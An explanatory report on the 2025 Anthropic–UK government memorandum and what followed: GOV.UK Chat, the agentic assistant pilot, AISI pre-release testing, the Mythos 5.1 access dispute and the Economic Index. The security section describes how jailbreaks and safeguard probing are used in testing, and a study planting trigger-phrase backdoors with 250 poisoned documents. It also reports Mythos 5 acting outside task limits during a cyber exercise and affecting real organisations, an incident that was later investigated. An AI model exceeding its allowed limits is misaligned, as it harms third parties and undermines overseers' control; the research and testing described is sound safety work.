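# The February 2025 memorandum of understanding between Anthropic and the UK government

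## What the memorandum says and how it came about

On 13 February 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the UK government signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of shared intentions, on using AI in public services, researching the security risks of AI and sharing data on its economic effects. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, signed for the government, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed for the company. The government published the text on GOV.UK the next day as *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). It is under 500 words long, voluntary and not legally binding.

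Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Its founders included former OpenAI executives Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Amazon had invested heavily in it, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services*.

The other party was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak set up in 2023. According to BCS, the chartered institute for IT, Labour moved the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and runs the government website GOV.UK, from the Cabinet Office into DSIT after coming to power in 2024. DSIT also housed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, including Claude, for serious risks. One minister could therefore sign on behalf of both GDS and AISI.

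### The setting in early 2025

A month before the signing, Keir Starmer's government had adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for building AI infrastructure and spreading the use of AI through the economy and the state. Ministers' pledges in response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* included at least a twentyfold expansion of the country's sovereign computing capacity by 2030 and a new supercomputer for researchers. For the public sector the plan had a method, "Scan, Pilot, Scale": survey what exists, test it on a small scale, then buy and extend what works. (Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who drafted the plan, took a lobbying post at Anthropic in 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, protested in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), but about Clifford's wish to go on chairing a public research funder,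 not about the memorandum.)

The government also agreed to create a new function, UK Sovereign AI, to partner with private companies and secure the country a stake in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release of 14 February, credited the Anthropic agreement to this "new Sovereign AI unit" and said the government would seek similar agreements with other leading AI companies.

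It is hard to tell how much of a unit existed by then. In a June 2025 House of Lords debate, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer pointed out that ministers had promised further details by spring and that spring was over. The following month an MP asked what progress DSIT had made with Anthropic since 14 February. The minister Feryal Clark replied in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the department had "continued to deepen its collaboration" through the Sovereign AI Unit, but she named no project. In April 2026, TechRound reported, the unit began a formal investment phase with up to £500 million for UK AI companies, a rather different job from brokering agreements with American developers. Its chair is the venture capitalist James Wise, and the OECD's entry *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) classes the unit as a novel kind of government fund.

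The AI Action Summit in Paris ended a few days before the signing, and the UK declined to sign the leaders' declaration there. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, later explained in a letter to another peer that the government agreed with much of the declaration but wanted more practical clarity on global governance. After the summit, Kyle went to the Munich Security Conference, where he announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

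The government announced the Anthropic agreement in the same press release, as the third of three headline points, after the new name and a new team to study the criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", though the release also ruled out any focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He also accepted that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The memorandum already uses the new name and is dated the day before the Munich speech, so officials evidently prepared the two announcements together.

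### The text, clause by clause

The memorandum opens with a preamble, the first of its three sections, in which the parties agree that AI could transform government and the economy, and declare a shared intention to work on "the most consequential opportunities" while keeping development responsible. The preamble imposes no specific obligations. The other two sections contain the substance, though their clauses vary considerably in weight.

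The firmest of them concerns work already under way. DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration", through Anthropic's existing partnership with AISI, to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose, and will work together to reduce those risks. Because the two organisations were research partners before February 2025, later joint work on model testing cannot simply be attributed to the memorandum.

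One stated aim is to improve online access to government information. The parties "are collaborating to explore the potential of advanced AI tools" for improving how citizens reach information and services. The present tense suggests that talks had started, but Amodei's statement in the press release suggests they had not, since he wrote that he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help. Either way, the text describes only exploring potential, and it does not mention Claude, GDS or GOV.UK, where a pilot later followed. A second aim is to "advance best practices" for the responsible use of frontier AI by public bodies. The government also promises to prioritise responsiveness to public needs, the preservation of privacy and the building of trust. This is the only undertaking the government gives by itself, and the memorandum includes no measure for judging whether the government has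 kept it.

Everything in the third section is a possibility. DSIT and Anthropic "intend to deepen our partnership by exploring additional opportunities", which puts them two steps away from doing anything, and they then name four areas:

- scientific progress, combining Anthropic's capabilities with British research and data;
- the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure;
- the "innovation economy", with Anthropic's tools supporting startups, universities and other organisations;
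- "situational awareness", drawing on the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series of studies that infer from Claude usage which work tasks people use AI for.

The Economic Index item is the most concrete of the four because it names an existing project and its purpose, which is to inform policy on how AI is entering the economy. The supply-chain item is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic bought chips and computing power at the time but did not make them, and the parties did not explain what it would contribute.

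### Legal status and omissions

The memorandum ends with two sentences on its legal status. The first describes it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Either side can therefore stop cooperating at any time, and neither can sue the other for doing so. "Without prejudice" means that the memorandum does not affect binding agreements. If Anthropic and a public body sign a contract, such as one for a pilot or for confidential access to a model, the memorandum does not change either side's obligations under it.

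The second sentence, on procurement, is clumsily worded ("It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions"), but it plainly means that signing gave Anthropic no claim to a government contract and did not take away its right to compete for one. Ministers have since treated procurement as a separate matter. When an MP asked in March 2026 how British AI firms would get fair access to government contracts, Kanishka Narayan (2026), then the junior minister for AI, pointed in *Government Departments* to a DSIT document called the AI Commercial Strategy.

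The memorandum omits much of what a contract would contain. It includes no sum of money, deadline, named deliverable, end date or provision for a review. It also has no terms on what public data Anthropic might handle, and does not require the company to submit its models for testing before release. Most of this is normal for a memorandum of understanding, which suits governments that want to announce cooperation without taking on obligations. But with so few terms, nobody can check whether the agreement has been kept.

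In March 2026 an MP asked whether DSIT had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memoranda. In reply, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, referred to the published texts and gave examples of work in progress, including an AI assistant that Anthropic was developing for GOV.UK. The answer contained no deliverable with a number or a date. The clearest official statement on data and money concerns the OpenAI memorandum. Narayan (2025), in *OpenAI*, wrote that it neither grants access to public data nor commits the government to any spending. The Anthropic memorandum contains no explicit assurance of this kind, but it does not grant access or promise funds.

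### Stronger versions in circulation

Anthropic's own announcement of the signing uses firmer wording than the memorandum in several places. The company wrote that the collaboration "will also establish best practices" for frontier AI in the public sector, whereas in the memorandum the signatories aimed only to advance them. The memorandum lists the Economic Index as one of four areas to explore, but the announcement says the collaboration "will also draw on" it. Anthropic also named Claude as the focus of the work on public services, and left out the sentences on legal status and procurement.

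The announcement closes with a list of public bodies that already used Claude, including the European Parliament's archives and Washington's health department. One British body on the list, Swindon Borough Council, had a Claude-based tool that turns complex documents into simpler formats for people with learning disabilities. Claude had reached the UK public sector before the memorandum through an ordinary commercial route, Amazon's cloud service.

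Some reporters claimed more than the company did. Frank Hersey (2025) published *US AI developer partners with UK government on sovereign AI* on the regulatory news service MLex at one minute past midnight on 14 February, perhaps before the memorandum's text was online. He reported that the government had appointed Anthropic to develop its plans for sovereign AI, and that the company would supply its assistant to government agencies. The first claim probably came from the press release, which credited the Sovereign AI unit; the word "sovereign" does not appear in the memorandum. The second claim describes a supply deal, but the parties had not signed one.

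The trade press made smaller errors. Verdict repeated Anthropic's phrase "establishing best practices", and Tech Monitor added the automation of administrative tasks, which the memorandum does not mention. The body of ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* kept to the memorandum's exploratory wording, but its headline could easily be read as news of a purchase.

### The end of DSIT

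Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, describes where its responsibilities went. AI strategy, the adoption of AI across the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. GDS went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and much of the science and innovation brief went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A new AI Taskforce would drive overall strategy from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new central office that includes 10 Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office.

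More detail came in a letter from three ministers dated 8 September, which the UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) records. Saskia Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that the business department would take AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and that the prime minister's office and the Treasury would share an AI Economics Institute. No official source assigns the memorandum's clauses to these bodies, but a match by subject looks like this:

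| Subject in the memorandum | Standing in the text | Nearest successor to DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Security research with AISI | Already under way | Cabinet Office |
| Access to government information online | Stated aim | DCMS, which now has GDS; Cabinet Office for AI adoption |
| Science | Possibility | Business department |
| Supply chain and infrastructure | Possibility | Business department |
| Startups and universities | Possibility | Business department |
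| Economic Index | Possibility | Perhaps the AI Economics Institute |

Public services and security research, the two most active strands, therefore ended up in different departments. Narayan, promoted to attend Cabinet, became AI minister jointly in the prime minister's office and the business department, neither of which runs GOV.UK. James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, noted that GDS had owed its early success to the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments, and that DCMS has traditionally had little such power.

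The memorandum's current status is unclear. It is absent from the Cabinet Office's fact sheet and from the UK government's closing notice on GOV.UK, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, which records only that the ministry existed until 2026 and that three departments divided its responsibilities. As late as March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), an answer about competition, still described the 2025 memoranda as a framework for voluntary collaboration. Since the abolition, no minister appears to have stated publicly whether the agreement with Anthropic passed to a successor or lapsed with the department that signed it. The text has neither an end date nor a clause on succession, and Koopman reported in September that a "small number of policy areas" from the old ministry had still not been assigned to a department.

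## Claude in public services: from the memorandum to GOV.UK

GDS has used Claude in two projects. GOV.UK Chat, now available in the GOV.UK app, is a chatbot that answers questions from published government guidance. The GOV.UK agentic assistant is a separate pilot, meant to guide a jobseeker through several steps and remember their circumstances between visits. "Agentic" AI carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The names are confusing because DSIT called the assistant "agentic AI powered GOV.UK Chat" in its first notice to suppliers and "GOV.UK Companion" in the later tender.

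### The tender for the assistant

The procurement began on 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after the memorandum was signed, when DSIT invited AI companies to a half-hour webinar. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), the notice containing the invitation, applied the Scan, Pilot, Scale method to AI agents, with a decision to continue or stop at each stage. It described the Scan stage in the past tense, as "two-way partnerships with AI vendors" and some research with users. The Pilot stage, in 2025/26, would test whether agents could help people aged 16 to 34 with education, apprenticeships and careers. If they could, the Scale stage would extend the service to everyone in 2026/27.

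DSIT wanted companies that were developing agents on their own large language models, which few companies anywhere were doing. It told consultancies, integrators and licensing firms that the first tenders would not be relevant to them unless they joined another bidder.

By August the timetable had slipped, and the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* gave late 2027 as the earliest date for a national rollout. Ministers asked AI labs to lend specialists for six to twelve months to build a prototype that the government would own. DSIT's tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), followed on 18 August, with an estimated value of £0 and a deadline of noon on 12 September. DSIT would choose the winner on a technical evaluation, and the work would run for a year from 1 October 2025, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027.

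On 27 January 2026, almost four months after the planned start, DSIT announced that it had chosen Anthropic. The pilot was "expected to begin later this year", according to the UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Yet on 16 March Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told an MP that GDS was already running the pilot and that it would be "concluding soon". These statements can both be right only if the pilot was far shorter than the twelve months in the tender, or Murray meant only an early stage of it. The MP had asked about user satisfaction, call-centre volumes and accuracy, but Murray gave no figures and said the final reporting would consider accuracy and value.

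Little about the assistant has become public since. In March 2026 the procurement page for DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) still had only the two notices and no award notice. DSIT may not have had to publish one, because it had classed the contract as below the relevant value threshold. In July the Government Digital Service wrote in *GOV.UK app one year of easier faster services in your pocket* (2026) that it was still "exploring how agentic AI could deliver even greater benefits". A day later, *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (Trendall, 2026) reviewed the government's digital plans without mentioning the assistant. The app pilot that the article lists as complete in March concerned local government services.

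As of early December 2026, no award notice, evaluation or decision to extend or scale up the assistant appears to be public. Under the tender, the first term was due to end on 1 October. Unless the late announcement moved the dates, the government has presumably either ended the work or extended it.

### What the assistant was meant to do

Suppose a 24-year-old has left a warehouse job and wants to become an electrician. If they ask GOV.UK Chat about apprenticeships, it only summarises the guidance and adds links. The assistant that Anthropic described in January 2026 would offer career advice suited to their experience, help them find training, explain what support they could get, and direct them to the right service. It would still remember the conversation if they came back a fortnight later. Users could control what it remembered and opt out at any time.

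Ministers had originally wanted more, speaking in August 2025 of agents that fill in forms and book appointments. For someone moving house, an agent might change the address on their digital driving licence, register them with a new GP and update their voter registration. Anthropic's description of the pilot covers guidance and routing but not forms or bookings. The pilot may therefore have avoided the riskiest tasks, where a mistake could change an official record as well as misinform someone, though neither party has published a specification.

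Anthropic also said its engineers would work alongside civil servants and developers at GDS so that the government could "independently maintain the system". It gave no date for a handover.

### GOV.UK Chat and its results

According to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), GDS began developing GOV.UK Chat in 2023, well before the memorandum, and first built it on OpenAI's technology. By October 2025, GDS was evaluating Claude. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the Lords that month, said the criteria for choosing a model were performance, security, data protection, cost and alignment with government standards. In the same answer, she said that civil servants were developing Chat entirely within GDS (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025).

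The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system uses retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which software finds relevant text and a language model writes an answer from it. DSIT published the details in an official transparency record in October 2025. GDS takes about 100,000 of GOV.UK's 700,000 pages, leaving out those likely to contain personal data, and splits them into roughly 700,000 passages. An Amazon model turns each passage into a set of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, software rejects it if it contains something like an email address or card number. Claude then classifies the question, the system retrieves the passages closest to it in meaning, and Claude drafts an answer from them. Before the user sees the answer, a model checks it for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The answer includes links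 to its sources.

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat with the public twice, first on the web and then in the GOV.UK app. The figures come from its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
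| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Other research | 99 usability tests with timed tasks; 15 people kept diaries for a week | 144 people compared answer speeds and formats; researchers observed 12 users |

The app pilot lasted four weeks and used Apple's system for distributing test versions, so every participant had an iPhone or another Apple device.

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest figures. GDS used subject experts and automated tools to mark the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of those that failed addressed only part of the question. GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists as well as to better models. During the same period it changed the model supplier and revised other parts of the system, and it has not published a comparison in which only the model differs. The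 published figures therefore don't show how much of the 14-point gain is due to Claude.

Chat answered 88% of in-scope questions in the latest results. In the web pilot, it sometimes gave no answer to unusually phrased questions, so GDS let it ask users what they meant. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the questions Chat answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer. The rest received a flawed answer or none, so people checking a benefit or a tax deadline have reason to follow the links.

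GDS also reported that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. With 45 respondents, these percentages correspond to 33 and 29 people, and the margin of error on the first would be roughly 13 points either way. The results are encouraging but are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS had put accuracy ahead of speed, and newer models were slower, but satisfaction went up when researchers simulated faster replies. GDS could show the start of an answer while Claude is still writing the rest, but it would have to redesign some of its safety checks.

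All 508 attempts during the pilots to trick Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer failed. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in March 2026 that GDS had worked on the safeguards with AISI and Anthropic. DSIT's transparency record, however, states that nobody can guarantee that every future attempt will fail.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made Chat available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in those seven weeks, and performance held at the level of the recent pilot. Trendall reported that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch, so Chat had by then reached between one and two per cent of them.

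Ministers hope that Chat will reduce the load on call centres, some of which take around 100,000 calls a day. The UK government's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* cites research suggesting that Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. Helplines remain open, and the government does not appear to have published any measured fall in calls.

In August 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) still called Chat "experimental" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), and the app itself was still in beta. Chat has been slower to reach the website. GDS intended to make it widely available there (*GOV.UK has entered the chat*, 2025), but by May 2026 it was promising only to "explore" the idea. In July it hoped to widen access later in the year, but no website launch appears to have followed by early December.

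People without a suitable smartphone therefore cannot use Chat, and some people who have one struggle to use it. Computer Weekly reported that Android users who navigate with an external keyboard could not select individual links in Chat's answers. This is inconvenient and also makes it harder for them to check whether an answer is accurate, because the links are the main way to do so.

### Did the memorandum lead to the pilot?

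Anthropic called the agentic assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. AI News' *Anthropic selected to build government AI assistant pilot* (2026) went further, describing DSIT as "operationalising" the agreement. The government's announcement of the partnership does not mention the memorandum, but Narayan cited the assistant when an MP asked about the memoranda's deliverables.

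The procurement record suggests that the tender originated in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which predates the memorandum and from which DSIT took its method. DSIT invited other developers to the webinar, ran an open competition, as the memorandum allowed, and scored the bids on technical merit. It would probably have held the same tender if Anthropic had not signed the memorandum.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have won without the memorandum. The company had been talking to DSIT about public services for months before the tender opened, and DSIT had described its Scan stage as partnerships with AI vendors. Engineers who already know what officials want can write a better technical bid. But DSIT has not published the number of bidders, their names or their scores, so the competition may have been close, or Anthropic may have been the only serious candidate. The known facts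 support only the claim that the memorandum helped the two sides get to know each other before Anthropic won the competition.

GOV.UK Chat is in some ways a more suggestive case, although Anthropic does not rely on it in its announcement. Chat fits the memorandum's stated aim of improving access to government information, and GDS was evaluating Claude for it within eight months of the signing. In the transparency record, DSIT gave the procurement type as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" and listed the company's role as general advice and engineering support. The label sounds like an arrangement with one company, but DSIT did not explain it, and no public document connects it with the memorandum. GDS says it chose the model on its merits. When a reader asked why GDS had not hosted an open model itself, its lead product manager, Sam Dub, replied that the team had also tested open-source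 models and picked the most accurate option with an acceptable delay.

### What each side gets from a free pilot

A free pilot lets the government find out whether an idea works before spending much on it. Baroness Lloyd defended this approach in February 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). She said that pilots would have to show measurable benefits to users before the government scaled them, and that contracts would include break clauses. Under the tender's terms, GDS also gets help from engineers who know the model well, without paying for their time.

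Anthropic benefits less directly. techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), a briefing from the technology trade association, told large AI companies that the winner could "establish the template for AI-powered public services globally" and described a "clear pathway to production deployment". DSIT had said in its first notice that the method should culminate in national-level procurements, and a company that has spent a year inside GDS would enter those with knowledge its rivals lack. The government has not promised Anthropic any of that later work.

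Asking for free work also reduces the number of firms that can bid. A large AI company can treat a year of unpaid engineering as marketing, but a small firm usually cannot, and techUK acknowledged that the terms limited participation. DSIT had marked the tender as suitable for small businesses and charities, but probably few of them could have afforded to do the work unpaid.

The larger worry is lock-in, where changing supplier becomes so difficult that the customer stays. This can happen without a restrictive contract, as developers adjust their instructions and tests to how one model behaves and staff learn that company's tools. After a year, a rival has to be much better to justify starting again, and the original supplier can begin to charge.

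The government and Anthropic have both responded to concerns about lock-in. Lloyd said that the state keeps the intellectual property from such pilots specifically to prevent it, and Anthropic says it wants GDS to be able to run the assistant without the company's involvement. These measures would protect the software around the model but would not give GDS the model itself. GDS would still need Anthropic's permission to run a version that depended on Claude, and would probably have to pay Anthropic for it.

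GOV.UK Chat is better evidence that the government can change supplier, because GDS has already switched it from OpenAI to Anthropic. GDS also says that it built the system to take new models as they appear and that it keeps its choice under review. The assistant may be harder to switch. Chat mostly needs a model that can write a faithful summary, but an agent has to plan several steps and use a person's history, and models differ more in how they do this. Even with a different model, Chat would still rely on Amazon for its hosting, search and database.

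techUK also expected DSIT to offer paid contracts as the pilot developed, for work such as integration, security, accessibility and independent testing. These would let smaller firms in and spread knowledge of the system beyond one supplier. In September 2025, however, they were still subject to approval, and techUK described them as "not confirmed".

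## Security research and economic data

GDS could evaluate Claude by checking its answers, but AISI and the government's economists depend on Anthropic for what they need. AISI needs access to unreleased models, and the economists need records of how people use the released ones. Only Anthropic can supply these, and the memorandum does not oblige it to do so.

### What AISI does with a model before release

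Pre-release testing starts when a developer gives AISI access to a model, sometimes without its usual safeguards. Testers first measure what the model can do by asking it expert questions in fields such as biology and giving it practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. They want the safeguards off at this stage because a model that refuses to answer may still have a dangerous ability. They then test the safeguards by trying to get the protected version to give help that it should refuse. AISI reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. Developers take part voluntarily, and AISI cannot stop a release.

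This work was already under way before the memorandum. In November 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyber attacks, software development and safeguards. The testers found that "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, often worked, even publicly available ones. When Anthropic announced the memorandum three months later, it said it would "continue to work closely" with AISI.

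The arrangement gives Anthropic free security testing by unusually skilled people. In September 2025 the company described how British and American government testers had probed its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. One attack technique worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of patching the one flaw.

In the March 2026 answer about the memoranda's deliverables, Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "addressed dozens of such issues before releasing their models", referring to vulnerabilities that AISI had helped to identify. This is the best official evidence that the testing changes the models released to the public, but he did not say how serious the flaws were or how many the companies had left unfixed.

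### Poisoned data and simulated networks

In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published the best-known joint research, a study of data poisoning. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, so an attacker could plant documents online to try to teach a model a hidden harmful behavior. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents.

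Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each designed to make the model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

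The result makes the attack look more feasible, since almost anyone could create 250 web pages. It does not show that someone could sabotage a leading commercial model this way. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards, producing gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and an attacker would still have to get the documents past a developer's filters.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos, the most capable line of Claude models, are closer to the institute's everyday work. In April 2026, AISI said the first version, Mythos Preview, "represents a step up over previous frontier models", according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. (AISI is not a regulator.) A month later it tested a newer version on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from beginning to end. The model completed "The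 Last Ones", which imitates a company's network, in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10, according to results quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

No model had completed Cooling Tower before, and a single success would have been enough to show that one could. The success rates are much less certain. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 80%. A simulated network with no defenders is also easier to attack than a real one.

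In July 2026, during an AISI cyber exercise with internet access, Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted, and it has since tightened the security and monitoring of its tests. Its researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the problem particularly marked in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic and AISI both published their investigations on 23 October. Between the incident and those reports, Anthropic reportedly released a newer version of Mythos without letting AISI test it first.

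### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. On 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had not let AISI test the model before release, although similar American organisations had received access. This was apparently the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute.

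Outside testing was clearly possible, since METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 to study its ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). AISI had good reason to want access too, because Anthropic's release documentation described Mythos 5.1 and its more heavily safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the news led to fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

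Anthropic gave only a partial explanation. Its launch announcement had limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had similarly restricted that model after a US government review. The article also mentions that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident. The pause may have contributed, but it would not explain what American officials said next.

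On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. A senior official also gave the reason "because they're American companies" and described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

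There is a reasonable case for the American position. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and a government may want to repair its own networks before more people have access. Yet AISI is a close ally's testing body, and its reports help developers fix the flaws that worry the US government. A short delay would do little harm to AISI's work if it still had time to test before release. If the American review lasted until the release date, AISI could only test the model after customers had it.

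Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had withheld from AISI within a month. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access after all, and said that the UK had worked closely with the US to secure it. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. When a reporter pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

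Later events have supported him so far. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, show that the system card, the safety report Anthropic publishes with a model, has a section on testing by AISI. The section is in the card's chapter on alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It is good evidence that AISI had the model before release, but not that AISI repeated its full set of cyber tests.

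On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told the MP David Reed that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA*). He named Anthropic among the developers with which the institute has strong relationships, but did not list the models.

| Claude model | AISI access |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tested, with a newer version in May |
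| Mythos 5 | Tested by July 2026 |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Reportedly none before release |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | Reportedly none before release; unconfirmed |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Tested, at least for alignment |

Anthropic did not break the memorandum in September. The parties had agreed only to continue their research collaboration, and the two organisations kept investigating the July incident throughout the dispute. The memorandum could not protect AISI's access from the US government, which had not signed it. Narayan regained that access by negotiating with Washington.

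### The letter to the Commons committee

Parliament encountered a different limit in December. In November, METR had published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on internal data Anthropic shared with it. Anthropic had removed some passages from the public version. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to ask about the redactions.

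Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) explains in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material is commercially very sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

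According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's central estimate of the speed-up in AI research was roughly 1.9 times, and that it could be as high as 3. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions. In a separate evaluation based on less internal information, METR (2026) thought it was unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

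Anthropic's second reason has some merit on safety grounds. If the missing details would help competitors move faster, publishing them could worsen the race that worries the committee. But Byrne's committee was asking on its own behalf, and White does not offer its members a confidential reading in the letter. They have to rely on METR, which saw the evidence, and on Anthropic's judgement about what to remove.

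The committee could not rely on the memorandum here. It covers research with AISI, not with METR, an independent American organisation, and it contains no terms on disclosure to Parliament. White did not mention the memorandum, though the letter ends by praising the company's work with AISI.

### How a conversation becomes economic data

The Economic Index is also based on data that only Anthropic holds, but in this case the company publishes much of what it derives from that data. Suppose an accountant asks Claude to find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. If the conversation is included in the Index's sample, an automated system reads it instead of an analyst. A Claude model then looks for the closest match in O*NET, a US government database that describes almost 20,000 work tasks. The model starts with broad groups of tasks and narrows them down to a specific one, because the full list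 is too long to search at once.

The system adds the conversation to the total for that task. Since O*NET links tasks to occupations, Anthropic can use these totals to report what share of Claude's use resembles the work of accountants, programmers or teachers. A second classification records how the person used Claude. Handing over the whole task counts as "automation", and working through it with Claude or learning from Claude counts as "augmentation".

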